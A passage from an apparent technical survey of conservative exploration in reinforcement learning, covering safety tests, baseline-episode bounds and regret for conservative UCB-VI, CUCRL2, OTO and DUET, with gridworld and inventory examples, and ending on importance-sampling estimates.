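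The test doesn't limit how quickly the learner uses its savings. After 90 baseline episodes it has saved 90, enough to run ten candidates in a row that earn nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* describes saving early and using the savings later as the main idea in most work on conservative exploration.

Some policies other than the baseline are also safe to run after a failed test. Wu and colleagues suggest that a bandit learner should play whichever action has the highest lower bound. If that action is not the baseline, it adds at least as much to the budget and causes less regret. They recommend this in practice, although they argue, without proof, that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. In the example, once an earlier candidate's lower bound has risen to 10.5, running it again adds 1.5 per episode to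 the budget instead of 1. The same safety argument applies, since 10.5 is a lower bound on the policy's value.

### Stored and recomputed estimates

The table keeps the first candidate's value at 4, even though running it produced new data about the states and actions it uses. Suppose recomputing the estimate with these data raises its pessimistic value to 8, though a single episode would rarely have such a large effect. The learner can then run the second candidate in episode 7, because 50 + 8 + 7 = 65 and the floor is 63, instead of first running two more baseline episodes.

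The published condition for conservative UCB-VI uses the stored pessimistic value that the learner computed for each candidate in the episode when that candidate ran. Daoudi and colleagues, including Garcelon, instead describe the algorithm as recomputing the value of each earlier candidate at the start of every episode, under the least favourable model that fits all the data so far.

The experiments in the 2020 paper may explain the difference. Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated past policies at each episode to get a better estimate of the budget. They say that re-evaluation would invalidate their regret proof for the version without episodes, because the new estimates depend on data collected after the policy ran. The version they tested therefore differs slightly from the one whose regret they bounded. The safety argument covers both versions because it only requires every estimate to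 be below the true value, regardless of when the learner computed it. Conservative UCB and the later algorithm of Yang and colleagues also recompute their lower bounds in every round.

Recomputed estimates can fall, because a run of poor rewards lowers the averages. The counted budget may then become negative even though the true condition still holds, since the true values of past policies have not changed. When this happens, the learner runs the baseline. A simple improvement is to keep the highest lower bound so far for each policy. This is valid whenever all the margins hold at once, which the proof already assumes.

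Storing the estimates takes less memory and computation than recomputing them, since the learner only has to keep a running total. To recompute them, it must remember every earlier candidate and repeat the backward calculation for each one. On a grid of twelve squares with ten steps, recomputing takes about 1,440 multiplications per policy, or roughly four million for 3,000 policies. A computer does this almost instantly, but the work grows with the square of the number of states.

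How much the learner gains from recomputation also depends on which episodes it keeps. The published pseudocode of conservative UCB-VI adds an episode to the data only if the learner ran a candidate. This simplifies the regret analysis, because the candidate episodes then look like an ordinary run of UCB-VI. However, baseline episodes then build up savings without adding any data, so while the learner keeps running the baseline, it proposes the same candidate with the same pessimistic value each time it starts from a given state. The version without episodes does learn from baseline data, and there is no safety reason to leave out the baseline episodes here. Including them would narrow the margins wherever the candidate and the baseline choose the same action.

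### When the baseline's value is unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows V(π_b) exactly. An estimate from historical data has error, and if the estimate is too low, the floor will be too low.

The remedy is to compute the floor from an upper bound on the baseline's value, which makes the test stricter. Daoudi and colleagues do this, and Garcelon and colleagues suggest it. Both then use a lower bound on the left side of the condition for the episodes in which the baseline ran.

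Using two different numbers for the baseline's value can greatly delay the first candidate. Suppose the learner knows only that the baseline is worth between 9 and 11. Each baseline episode then adds 9 to the counted total and 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 to the floor. The counted budget shrinks by 0.9 per episode, so waiting doesn't help unless the interval narrows. If the interval is 9.5 to 10.5, each baseline episode adds only 0.05 to the budget, and the learner has to run 109 of them, instead of five, before it can try the first candidate. Garcelon and colleagues call this kind of approach very pessimistic in the setting without episodes, and suggest that better strategies may exist.

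The bandit paper of Wu and colleagues contains one. The baseline's value on the left side of the condition is the same unknown number as on the right, so the learner can combine the two terms before it inserts a bound. If all episodes start in the same state, the condition becomes

[ sum of L(π_j) over earlier candidate episodes ] + L(π_k) ≥ ( (1 − α) · k − n ) · V(π_b).

Now V(π_b) appears only once, and replacing it with an upper bound is always safe. If its coefficient is negative, the condition holds whatever the value of V(π_b).

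With an upper bound of 11, the first candidate still fails the test after five baseline episodes, because its pessimistic value of 4 is less than (5.4 − 5) × 11 = 4.4. After six, the right side is (6.3 − 6) × 11 = 3.3 and the candidate passes. The uncertainty about the baseline adds one episode to the wait. With an upper bound of 10.5, the wait is also six episodes, compared with 109 when the learner uses separate bounds.

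A learner in this position should keep its baseline episodes because they are direct evidence of the baseline's value. If returns have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 400 past episodes has a standard error of 0.1, which is 1% of a baseline value of 10.

### The gridworld experiment

Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on the three-by-four grid with ten-step episodes. The learner starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the pit is in the middle row. The baseline avoids the pit, but from either of the two squares next to the goal, it has only a 50% chance of stepping into the goal.

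The experiment rescales the rewards (−2 for an ordinary step, −20 for the pit and 10 for the goal) to lie between 0 and 1. Some rescaling is necessary when rewards can be negative. If the baseline had a value of −10, a floor of 95% of that value would be −9.5, and the baseline itself would fall below it.

Rescaling also changes what the conservative level means. After linear rescaling, an ordinary step is worth 0.6, the goal 1 and the pit 0. A policy that takes ten steps without reaching the goal or the pit now earns 6 instead of losing 20. The size of a permitted 5% loss therefore depends on where the designer puts zero. In a business, zero could mean no revenue, but a grid has no such natural choice.

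Plain UCB-VI was the optimistic learner that was below the floor 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes, with α = 0.05. The condition is cumulative, so a deficit from the first few episodes counts as a violation in every later episode until the learner makes it up. The figure therefore does not mean that 83% of its policies were worse than the floor.

Garcelon and colleagues plot conservative UCB-VI's margin above the floor but do not give a violation rate. Daoudi and colleagues later ran the algorithm on a similar grid with the same baseline policy and ten-step episodes. They set α to 0.1 and used rewards of 0.5 for the goal, −1 for the pit and 0 elsewhere. They computed each policy's value from the true model of the grid, so that errors in the learner's estimates could not hide a violation, and found that the algorithm never violated the condition.

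The reported results cover five runs, too few to measure a small failure rate. An algorithm that failed in a third of all runs would still have about a 13% chance of completing five runs without a violation. The proof, which applies to any grid as long as the margins are valid, is stronger evidence for safety.

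## The switching test when there are no episodes

The episodic test depends on resets, which the shop doesn't have. Garcelon and colleagues developed CUCRL2 for tasks like this. It adds a safety test to UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, which divides time into runs of varying length and follows one policy in each. At the start of a run, it looks for the policy with the highest gain under the most favourable plausible model. The run ends when the learner has taken some action in some state as many times during the run as before it. CUCRL2 tests the optimistic policy before each run and uses the baseline instead if the test fails.

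The conservative condition now has to hold after every step, not only after every episode. The learner cannot compute its own expected total exactly, so it needs a lower bound on that total. It also needs an upper bound on the baseline's total. Garcelon and colleagues assume the learner knows the baseline's gain and bias from past operation.

### Bounds on the two totals

Over a fixed number of steps, a policy's expected total reward differs from the number of steps times its gain by at most the span of its bias. This holds for every starting state, so the learner doesn't need to work out where each run was likely to start.

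Suppose run j lasts T_j steps. Let g_j be a pessimistic estimate of its policy's gain, and w_j the span of the values that come with that estimate. For the baseline, g_b and w_b are the true gain and span. After k runs and t = T₁ + … + T_k steps,

learner's expected total ≥ (T₁ g₁ − w₁) + … + (T_k g_k − w_k)

baseline's expected total ≤ t g_b + w_b.

The learner subtracts a span for every run, because each policy may start in a state that is bad for it. The baseline on the right side runs without interruption, so it needs only one span.

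### Computing a pessimistic gain

UCRL2 keeps a set of plausible models, in which every reward and every next-state distribution lies within some margin of the observed averages. Jaksch and colleagues search this set with extended value iteration, which computes the highest plausible total reward over one step, then two, and so on. Each update, called a backup, uses the highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the margin allows from the next states with the lowest values to the one with the highest.

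CUCRL2 evaluates the candidate with the same method, but under the least favourable assumptions. It keeps the candidate's action, takes the lowest plausible reward, and moves probability to the next state with the lowest value.

Suppose a policy earns nothing in state A and 1 per step in state B. In the data, it moves from A to B with probability 0.5 and from B to A with probability 0.1, which gives a gain of 0.833. If the margins allow the reward in B to be 0.05 lower and each transition probability to differ by 0.1, the least favourable model has a reward of 0.95 in B, a probability of 0.4 of moving from A to B, and a probability of 0.2 of moving from B to A. The first backup adds 0 to the value of A and 0.95 to the value of B. The next three add 0.38 and 0.76, then 0.53 and 0.68, then 0.59 and 0.65. Both increases approach the pessimistic gain of 0.633, and the difference between the values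 of B and A approaches the span of 1.58. The policy's guaranteed reward is 4.75 over 10 steps and about 62 over 100.

The calculation stops when the increases are nearly the same in every state. The permitted difference is 1/√t at step t, for rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner subtracts it from the estimated gain to be safe. I.e., g_j in the formulas already includes this subtraction. If v(s) is the computed value of state s, the result satisfies

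g_j + v(s) ≤ r(s) + E[ v(next state) ]

under every plausible model, including the true one. Adding this up over T_j steps cancels the values in the middle, as in the formula for gain and bias, and leaves the lower bound T_j g_j − w_j.

### The length of the next run

The learner has to test a candidate before running it, but the length of the run depends on which states and actions come up. UCRL2's stopping rule prevents a run from lasting longer than all the time before it, but this limit is too loose to be useful. At α = 0.1, a candidate with a pessimistic gain of zero could fall short of the required reward by 90% of the baseline's reward per step, for as long as the entire history. The surplus built up over that history is at most about 10% per step, so the candidate would never pass.

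CUCRL2 therefore adds a second stopping rule, which lets a run last at most one step longer than the previous one. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) introduced this rule for an algorithm that draws a random plausible model at the start of each run and follows the best policy for it. The rule bounds a run's length using only what the learner knows when the run starts, which both the paper's regret proof and the safety test require. If the first run lasts one step, a run that starts after 10,000 steps can last at most 141 steps instead of 10,000.

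The disadvantage is that the learner switches more often. For 28 combinations of stock level and order size over 70,000 months, the bound of Jaksch and colleagues allows about 400 runs under UCRL2's own rule, while the bound of Ouyang and colleagues allows about 6,600 with both rules.

### The final test

Putting the two bounds into the conservative condition gives

[ T₁ (g₁ − (1 − α) g_b) − w₁ ] + … + [ T_k (g_k − (1 − α) g_b) − w_k ] − (1 − α) w_b ≥ 0.

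Each bracket is one run's contribution to the budget. For a baseline run, the pessimistic gain is g_b, so the bracket equals α T_j g_b − w_b.

Only T_k is unknown. If the candidate's pessimistic gain is below (1 − α) g_b, each extra step lowers the left side, so the learner assumes the longest possible run, T_{k−1} + 1 steps. If the pessimistic gain is above that level, extra steps help, and the learner counts none of them in advance. The test is therefore:

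[ sum of the brackets for runs 1 to k − 1 ] − (1 − α) w_b − w_k + (T_{k−1} + 1) · min{ 0, g_k − (1 − α) g_b } ≥ 0.

This covers every step of the candidate's run, including the last, because no shorter run can do worse than the case the learner assumed.

In the shop with α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.5085 a month and each baseline month adds 0.0565 to the budget, before subtracting spans. Suppose a candidate has a pessimistic gain of 0.4 and a span of 2, and the previous run lasted 50 months. The learner must allow for 51 months, each 0.1085 below the floor, plus the span, or 7.5 in total. The budget takes about 133 baseline months to reach that amount.

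The preprint of Garcelon and colleagues prints a different test, which compares past runs with g_b instead of (1 − α) g_b and omits the candidate's span w_k. Under that test, a baseline run contributes −w_b however long it lasts, so a learner that starts with the baseline would never build up a budget, and no candidate could ever pass. Omitting w_k makes the test too lenient, because it ignores the reward that a candidate may lose before it settles down.

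The proof in the appendix uses the correct form. It starts from the inequality that holds when the test fails, which has α g_b for every earlier step on one side and the losses, including the candidate's span, on the other. Rearranging this inequality gives exactly the negation of the test derived above, so the mistakes seem to be in the displayed equations and not in the analysis.

### What the repeated spans cost

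Even the corrected test is slow to approve a first candidate. The span of the baseline's bias in the shop is 0.651, which is more than the baseline saves in eleven months at α = 0.1. The first runs are shorter than that, so each of them lowers the counted budget. If the runs last one month, two months, three months and so on, the counted budget first reaches zero after 276 months, even if the learner subtracts nothing for the candidate. Runs that end early make the wait longer.

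Most of this wait is avoidable. When the baseline runs several times in a row, the policy does not change, so the learner needs to subtract only one span for the whole stretch. But it cannot simply drop the other spans, because they also cover a loss that can occur when the learner returns to the baseline after a candidate. The baseline may then start in a bad state and fall short of its gain by up to one span. The published test subtracts nothing explicitly for this loss, but it is still safe because the extra spans from the opening stretch of baseline runs cover it.

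A learner could instead subtract one span for each unbroken stretch of baseline runs and keep one more in reserve for the next return. In the shop, the counted budget would then reach zero after 34 months instead of 276.

### Why the analysis requires every policy to mix

A single gain and span describe a policy well only if the policy mixes, meaning that its starting state eventually stops mattering. Suppose a policy never moves between states B and C, and earns 1 per step in B and nothing in C. If the margins allow a 1% chance per step of moving from B to C, the pessimistic gain is 0 and the span is 100. More data can reduce the allowed chance to 0.1%, but the pessimistic gain stays at 0 and the span rises to 1,000. The learner could collect reward in B indefinitely without obtaining a useful lower bound.

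The ergodicity assumption rules out such cases, because this policy never gets from B to C. Garcelon and colleagues measure how well the policies mix by the worst-case diameter, Υ, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states under any policy that picks one fixed action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic span is at most Υ.

UCRL2 needs only a finite diameter, D, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the learner uses the fastest policy for that pair. Jaksch and colleagues explain why this is enough for an optimistic calculation. If one state's value exceeded another's by more than D, a learner in the worse state could travel to the better one and lose at most D in reward on the way. The optimistic values already assume the best actions, so they cannot differ by more than D. A pessimistic calculation has to follow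 the candidate's actions, which may take a very long time to reach the better state or never reach it.

The two diameters can be very different. If monthly demand in the shop is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, the diameter is 7 months. But a manager who never orders will never get from an empty shelf to a full one, so the worst-case diameter is infinite. The baseline does not reach every state either, because it never returns to five or six units once the stock has fallen to four. The inventory problem therefore does not satisfy the ergodicity assumption.

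The safety test is still valid, because the lower bound on a policy's reward requires only that the true model is plausible and that the pessimistic calculation has stopped. But the spans are no longer guaranteed to be small enough for the learner to explore. The regret bound and the bound on the number of baseline steps both contain Υ, so neither is informative for the shop.

The shop also suggests a weaker requirement. Whatever the manager orders, the shop has at least a one-in-seven chance of selling out each month, so under every policy the shelf empties within seven months on average. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) define a policy's hitting radius as the longest expected time to reach a central state from any starting state, with the central state chosen to minimize that time. They prove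 that the span of a policy's bias is at most four times its hitting radius. In the shop, every policy has a hitting radius of at most 7, even though Υ is infinite.

Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative exploration without resets can avoid the ergodicity assumption and the dependence on Υ. Zurek and colleagues removed a similar assumption from a related problem, in which a learner uses fixed records to find a high-gain policy. The error bound for their pessimistic algorithm depends only on the span and hitting radius of the best policy, so other policies may mix badly or not at all.

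Zurek and colleagues' result requires some data from states that the best policy visits only before it settles down. They show that without such data, no amount of data from the states the policy keeps visiting is enough. A conservative learner may have trouble getting this data, since the baseline may never visit those states. The learner also needs a lower bound for every candidate before running it, while Zurek and colleagues guarantee only the quality of the final policy. The original question is therefore still open.

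### The inventory and maintenance experiments

Garcelon and colleagues ran CUCRL2 on the inventory problem for 70,000 months and averaged the results over 100 simulations. At first its regret grew at the baseline's rate of 0.038 a month. Once CUCRL2 had built up a budget, it alternated between optimistic policies and the baseline, and eventually it behaved like UCRL2. This took longer for smaller values of α. In the first 15,000 months, CUCRL2 never violated the condition at any of the levels tested, while UCRL2 often did, especially when α was small.

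These simulations used narrower margins than the proof does. If δ is 0.05 and the learner has tried an order size at some stock level 2,500 times (70,000 months divided equally among the 28 combinations), the proof's margin for the next-state distribution is about 6. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this scale, so that margin rules out no distribution. With the formula used in the simulations, the margins for the seven possible next states add up to about 0.15. The simulations therefore support the practical version of the algorithm, which the proof does not cover.

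The second experiment is about maintaining a machine with redundant components that share the load and wear out at random. Replacing a component costs money, each maintenance visit adds a fixed cost, and there is a penalty if all components fail. The problem has 121 states and four actions, which fits two components with eleven levels of wear each. The baseline replaces components once their wear passes a threshold, but picks a random action 30% of the time. Its gain is 0.82, and the best possible gain is 0.89.

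Here α was only 0.001, so a cumulative loss of just over 0.1% counted as a violation. Partly because the condition was so strict, UCRL2 violated it 53% of the time up to step 140,000. The machine also broke down completely several times. CUCRL2 never violated the condition, though it explored more slowly.

At this level, a step with no reward uses up the budget built up over about 1,000 baseline steps, so CUCRL2 could do very little risky exploration. However, it also learns from the baseline steps, and this baseline tries all four actions in the states it visits. CUCRL2 could therefore narrow its margins for other policies without using any of this budget.

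## How much time the baseline policy must run

When the test fails, the learner runs the baseline and usually earns less reward than the best policy would have. The reward lost to this protection therefore depends mainly on how often the test fails. Garcelon and colleagues derived limits for both of their algorithms, and Yang and colleagues later worked out how much improvement was possible.

### Two sources of regret

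In tasks with episodes, the regret has two parts:

regret = regret in candidate episodes + (number of baseline episodes) × Δ₀.

Here Δ₀ = V* − V(π_b) is the gap between the best policy's value, V*, and the baseline's. The candidate episodes amount to an ordinary run of UCB-VI, so their regret grows with the square root of their number. The second part is the regret from running the baseline for protection. If the baseline is already optimal, Δ₀ is zero and running it adds no regret.

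### Counting baseline episodes

The proof uses the last episode in which the learner ran the baseline. The test failed at the start of that episode, which limits how many baseline episodes the learner can have run.

Suppose the learner had already run n baseline episodes and m candidate episodes by then. Let κ = α V(π_b), the amount that one baseline episode adds to the budget. Rearranging the failed test gives

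κ (n + m + 1) < sum of [ V(π_b) − L(π_j) ] over the m earlier candidates and the rejected one.

The right side can only be large while the learner is uncertain about its candidates. Each candidate is the optimistic policy of its episode, so its optimistic value U(π_j) is at least V*. It follows that

V(π_b) − L(π_j) ≤ U(π_j) − L(π_j) − Δ₀.

The difference U − L is the width of the candidate's confidence interval. Margins shrink in proportion to 1/√N after N visits to a state and action, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N. The widths of m candidates therefore add up to at most C√m, where C depends on the size of the problem and on logarithms of K. Leaving out a constant for the rejected candidate, we get

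κ (n + 1) ≤ C√m − (κ + Δ₀) m.

The square root is larger when m is small, but the linear term eventually overtakes it. The right side is largest at m = C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)²), where it equals C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)). Since n + 1 is the total number of baseline episodes,

number of baseline episodes ≤ C² / ( 4κ (κ + Δ₀) ).

The length of the run matters only through the logarithms in C.

For example, if the baseline's value is 5 and C is 20, the average width is at most 10 over the first four candidate episodes and at most 2 over the first hundred.

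| Gap Δ₀ | Baseline episodes, α = 0.1 | Their regret | Baseline episodes, α = 0.05 | Their regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 533 | 267 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 178 | 356 |
| 5 | 36 | 182 | 76 | 381 |

The learner needs fewer baseline episodes when the gap is large, because good candidates add more to the budget once it can recognise them. But each baseline episode then adds more regret, and the total regret rises slightly. Halving α roughly doubles the number of baseline episodes when the gap is large, and quadruples it when there is no gap.

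The baseline's value has a similar effect to α because the two are multiplied together in κ. A baseline with a low value adds little to the budget, so the learner has to run it for longer. The designer's choice of zero on the reward scale therefore affects both the floor and how long the baseline must run.

### The bound for the gridworld

With L = ln(3KHSA/δ), the bound that Garcelon and colleagues prove for conservative UCB-VI is

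number of baseline episodes ≤ [ (200 H⁵S²A + 128 H⁵SA) L² + 16 H³L ] / ( 4κ (κ + Δ₀) ).

The main text describes this as logarithmic in the length of the run, although the appendix has the square of a logarithm.

The three-by-four grid has S = 12, A = 4 and H = 10, so the factor 200 H⁵S²A is about 1.15 × 10¹⁰. With δ = 0.05 and the experiment's roughly 3,000 episodes, L² is about 334. No policy can earn more than 10 in an episode, so at α = 0.05 the denominator is at most 5.3, whatever the values of the baseline and the best policy. The bound therefore allows at least 770 billion baseline episodes. It would limit the number of baseline episodes only in a run of more than about 3.5 trillion episodes.

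Some of this is slack in the proof, because the appendix seems to include an extra factor of H when it adds up the margins. The bound depends on the square of that sum, so removing the factor would divide the bound by about 100, which still leaves more than seven billion episodes. The split above also requires multiplying the number of baseline episodes by the gap, but the printed regret bound adds that number without the gap. Yang and colleagues include the gap when they quote the result.

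The formula still shows that the regret added by the protection stays nearly constant while the regret from exploration keeps growing, and how the added regret changes with α and the baseline's value. But it cannot be used to predict whether the first useful switch will come after fifty episodes or fifty thousand, because it covers every process with the same number of states and actions, and most are much easier than the worst one. Simulating the algorithm on a few plausible models of the process, with the margins it will actually use, would be more informative for planning a real deployment.

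### Baseline steps in continuing tasks

CUCRL2's regret includes one more term, for a loss of up to one span each time the learner returns to the baseline.

The counting argument again starts from the last time the test failed. Let X be the number of steps before that baseline run. Garcelon and colleagues obtain an inequality of the form

α g_b X ≤ B + c√X.

The term c√X comes from the confidence intervals. B comes mostly from the spans that the test subtracts, one for each run. There are at most √(2SAT ln T) runs in T steps, so B is of order √T. Solving for X gives a number of baseline steps of order √T/(α g_b), plus a term of order 1/(α g_b)², up to logarithms.

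Total regret is still of order √T, as for UCRL2 without the protection. But the bound on baseline steps is much weaker than the one for episodes. Garcelon and colleagues take this as a sign that conservative exploration is harder in reinforcement learning than in bandits, where the number of baseline rounds does not grow with √T.

However, the √T may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The inequality covers only the steps before the last baseline run, so the proof could count the runs in the first X steps, of which there are at most √(2SAX ln X), instead of the runs in all T steps. The smaller terms in B allow the same change. The right side then grows roughly as √X and the left side as X, so X cannot exceed a limit of order 1/(α g_b)², up to logarithmic factors. If this is right, the number of baseline steps grows only logarithmically in continuing tasks too.

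The limit would still contain the worst-case diameter, which is infinite in the shop. A larger gap would not improve the limit either, because the proof replaces the baseline's gain with the optimal gain early on and so drops the difference between them.

### The least a learner must save

Yang and colleagues define the budget of a sequence of candidate policies as the furthest that the sequence's running total value falls below the floor. To run the whole sequence, a learner must save at least this much from baseline episodes. If it saves this much first, it can run the sequence without interruption.

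A candidate's shortfall is

(1 − α) V(π_b) − V(π) = [ V* − V(π) ] − (κ + Δ₀).

After t candidate episodes, the total shortfall is therefore the regret so far minus (κ + Δ₀)t. If the regret is at most C√t, the shortfall is at most C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)), by the same calculation as before. In the example with C = 20, α = 0.1 and a gap of 2, the bound on the shortfall peaks at 40 after 16 candidate episodes and returns to zero after 64. The learner needs 80 baseline episodes to offset a shortfall of 40.

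This calculation also explains why saving everything first seemed to need so many baseline episodes. In the version Wu and colleagues analysed, the learner saves enough to cover its worst-case regret over the entire run. For 10,000 candidate episodes that would be 20 × 100 = 2,000, which takes 4,000 baseline episodes to save. But the later candidates do better than the floor and make up for the early losses, so the savings only have to cover the low point.

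The same reasoning gives a lower bound for every algorithm. In a process with S states, A actions and H steps, no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of √(H³SAt) after t episodes. A conservative algorithm has two options. It can run the baseline at least H³SA/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) times, up to a constant, and lose Δ₀ each time. Or it can run the baseline less often, but then there is a process in which its candidates need more savings than it has. Its worst-case regret over K episodes is therefore at least of order

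√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀ / ( κ (κ + Δ₀) ),

provided that K is large enough. The second term goes to zero with the gap, as it should. The earlier lower bound of Wu and colleagues for bandits applies only when the gap is large compared with κ.

Compared with the bound for conservative UCB-VI, the second term is smaller by a factor of H²S, or 1,200 on the grid, even before counting constants. It also covers processes whose transition probabilities change from step to step, which are harder to learn. Still, H³SA/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) is at least 36,000 for the gridworld, twelve times the length of the experiment. This figure leaves out constants and refers to the hardest process of that size, so the learner did not necessarily need 36,000 baseline episodes on this grid.

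If the learner knows the gap, a simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms. It runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order H³SA/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), and then switches permanently to an ordinary optimistic algorithm. But a learner that knew the gap would already know how good the best policy is, so Yang and colleagues give a second algorithm that uses the usual test with lower bounds and has regret of the same order. Their theorem requires the total error of the lower bounds to grow no faster than √(H³SAt). Their tabular recursion does not always give a lower bound on the candidate's value, so the matching result for tables depends on replacing it with an equally tight one that does. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* proves an extra regret term of similar form for a stricter condition.

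The lower bound also depends on how Yang and colleagues model the baseline. In their setup, choosing it gives a fixed reward and ends the episode at once, so the learner gets no information about the process. A learner that keeps the data from a real baseline might need fewer baseline episodes.

### Exploring first and repaying later

Because the conservative condition applies after every episode, the learner must accumulate enough reward to cover possible losses before it explores. If only the final total matters, it can explore first and make up the losses afterwards. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this second case in bandit problems where the learner starts with data from an earlier policy.

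With one round left, new information has no use, and it makes sense to play the action with the highest lower bound. With many rounds left, the optimistic choice is better, because the learner can use what it finds out. The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues, called OTO (offline-to-online), switches between these two choices according to a budget:

budget = pessimistic surplus of the exploratory rounds + b × (safe rounds so far + rounds still to come).

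In a safe round, the learner plays the action with the highest lower bound, which adds b to the budget. The surplus is measured against a benchmark slightly below the best lower bound in the original records, and it includes the optimistic action under consideration. Counting the rounds still to come lets the learner use budget from safe rounds it has not yet played. OTO therefore explores at the start and becomes more cautious if exploring doesn't improve its results. When the number of rounds is unknown, OTO assumes two and doubles the number each time it reaches it, so it explores briefly after each doubling.

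One simulation had 20 actions. Ten were worth 0.5 each, and the records contained 200 observations of each of them. Of the other ten, nine were worth 0.25 and one was worth 0.75. Over 200 rounds, always choosing safe actions gave lower regret than optimism, because there was too little time to find the best action and benefit from it. Over 2,000 rounds, optimism did much better. OTO started optimistically in both cases and went back to safe actions only in the shorter run.

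Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO's average loss per round, relative to the earlier policy, is at most b plus a term for the uncertainty in the records. For the 2,000-round simulation this bound is 0.51, but the earlier policy earns only 0.5 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing. They state the result for every round, but when the number of rounds is known in advance, the proof covers only the last one. A learner that explores first can be much further behind the earlier policy in the middle of the run. The doubling version avoids this problem because it never counts on more future rounds to make up its losses than it has already played.

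Sentenac and colleagues also tested OTO on advertising data, where each action was a model that chooses which advertisement to show. When one of the new models was better than the existing one, a cautious strategy earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and an optimistic strategy earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better strategy in both cases. Choosing the model with the best score on held-out production data did consistently worse, because the existing model had selected those data.

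### A loss limit that hardly grows

Under a floor of (1 − α) times the baseline's reward, the permitted shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the run. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* presents DUET, an algorithm that limits the shortfall much more tightly over long runs. DUET applies to semi-bandits, in which the learner picks a set of items in each round, such as the links of a network route, and observes the loss of each one.

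In each round, DUET follows a learning algorithm with some probability and the baseline otherwise. It doubles this probability only when the estimated losses show that the learning algorithm has gained enough over the baseline to offset what DUET might lose by following it more often. If the learning algorithm falls too far behind the best fixed choice, DUET restarts it at a low probability and lets it fall further behind before the next restart.

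In the simplest case, the learner picks one item per round and losses lie between 0 and 1. If the baseline picks every item with probability at least p, DUET's expected loss relative to the baseline over T rounds is at most

2 × ( 3 + log₂(2T/p), with the logarithm rounded up ).

For p = 0.05, DUET's limit on the loss is 44 after 10,000 rounds and 58 after a million. If the baseline earns 0.5 per round, a conservative condition with α = 0.05 permits losses of 250 and 25,000 over the same periods. The conservative condition is stricter early on, permitting a loss of only 2.5 after 100 rounds, when DUET's limit is 30. DUET's guarantee also holds only on average over runs.

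The requirement that the baseline try every item is essential. Suppose the baseline always picks item 1, and item 2 is either better or worse by a small amount ε. If the learner may lose at most B when item 2 is worse, it can try item 2 only B/ε times, but it needs about 1/ε² tries to tell whether item 2 is better. When ε is much smaller than 1/B, that many tries would exceed the loss limit, so if item 2 is better, the learner loses ε in most rounds by not picking it. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* uses this argument to show that a logarithmic loss limit can force a regret of order T/log T, far more than √T.

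A baseline that picks every item provides this information without extra loss. If the baseline leaves some items out, the learner needs a loss limit that grows faster. The conservative condition provides one because it permits a loss of κK after K episodes, which is eventually enough to test any alternative.

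## Estimating policies by reweighting recorded episodes

The tests described so far rely on counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. This works for a shop with seven stock levels, but not for a robot whose position and speed can take any value, because the learner may never visit the same state twice. Importance sampling weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely it would have been under the candidate policy than under the policy that generated it, which avoids estimating the transitions. Daoudi and colleagues built their conservative algorithm, COPTIMIST, on this method.

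### The weight of an episode

Let τ be an episode with states s₁, …, s_H and actions a₁, …, a_H, and let f(τ) be its total reward. Its probability under a policy π is

q(τ | π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H).

The learner does not know the factors written with p, but they are the same under the policy μ that collected the episode. They therefore cancel in the ratio:

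w(τ) = q(τ | π) / q(τ | μ) = [ π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁) ] · … · [ π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H) ].

The estimate of the candidate's value is the average of w(τ) f(τ) over the recorded episodes. It is correct on average because episode τ occurs with probability q(τ | μ), and multiplying by the weight w(τ) turns this into q(τ | π). The learner needs a record of the action probabilities, and μ must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. In 2015, work on high-confidence off-policy evaluation used the same weights to approve a single switch.

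Suppose a past policy chooses action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1 in every state, while the candidate policy chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. A recorded one-step episode then has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 if the action was B and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 if it was A.

These ratios multiply over the ten steps, so an episode with ten B steps has a weight of 8¹⁰, or about 10⁹. The candidate would produce such an episode 11% of the time, but the past policy does so once in ten billion episodes. A typical recorded episode has nine A steps and one B step, and its weight is about 0.00001. Almost every data set therefore gives an estimate close to zero, and the average over data sets is correct only because a few extremely rare ones give enormous estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the weight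 has roughly a normal distribution because it is a sum of H terms. The weight itself is therefore very skewed.

If total rewards lie between 0 and f_max, the variance of an estimate from n episodes is at most f_max² d₂/n, where d₂ is the mean squared weight. *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) calls n/d₂ the effective number of trajectories. In the example, d₂ is 6.44 for one step and 6.44¹⁰, or about 120 million, for ten. A thousand recorded episodes are therefore equivalent to about 155 episodes of the candidate in the one-step problem, and to far less than one in the ten-step problem. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that the variance of whole-episode importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon under mild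 conditions.

### Pooling the data of past policies

A learner that has already tried several policies can use all of their episodes together. The balance heuristic divides by the average probability of the episode under the policies that ran:

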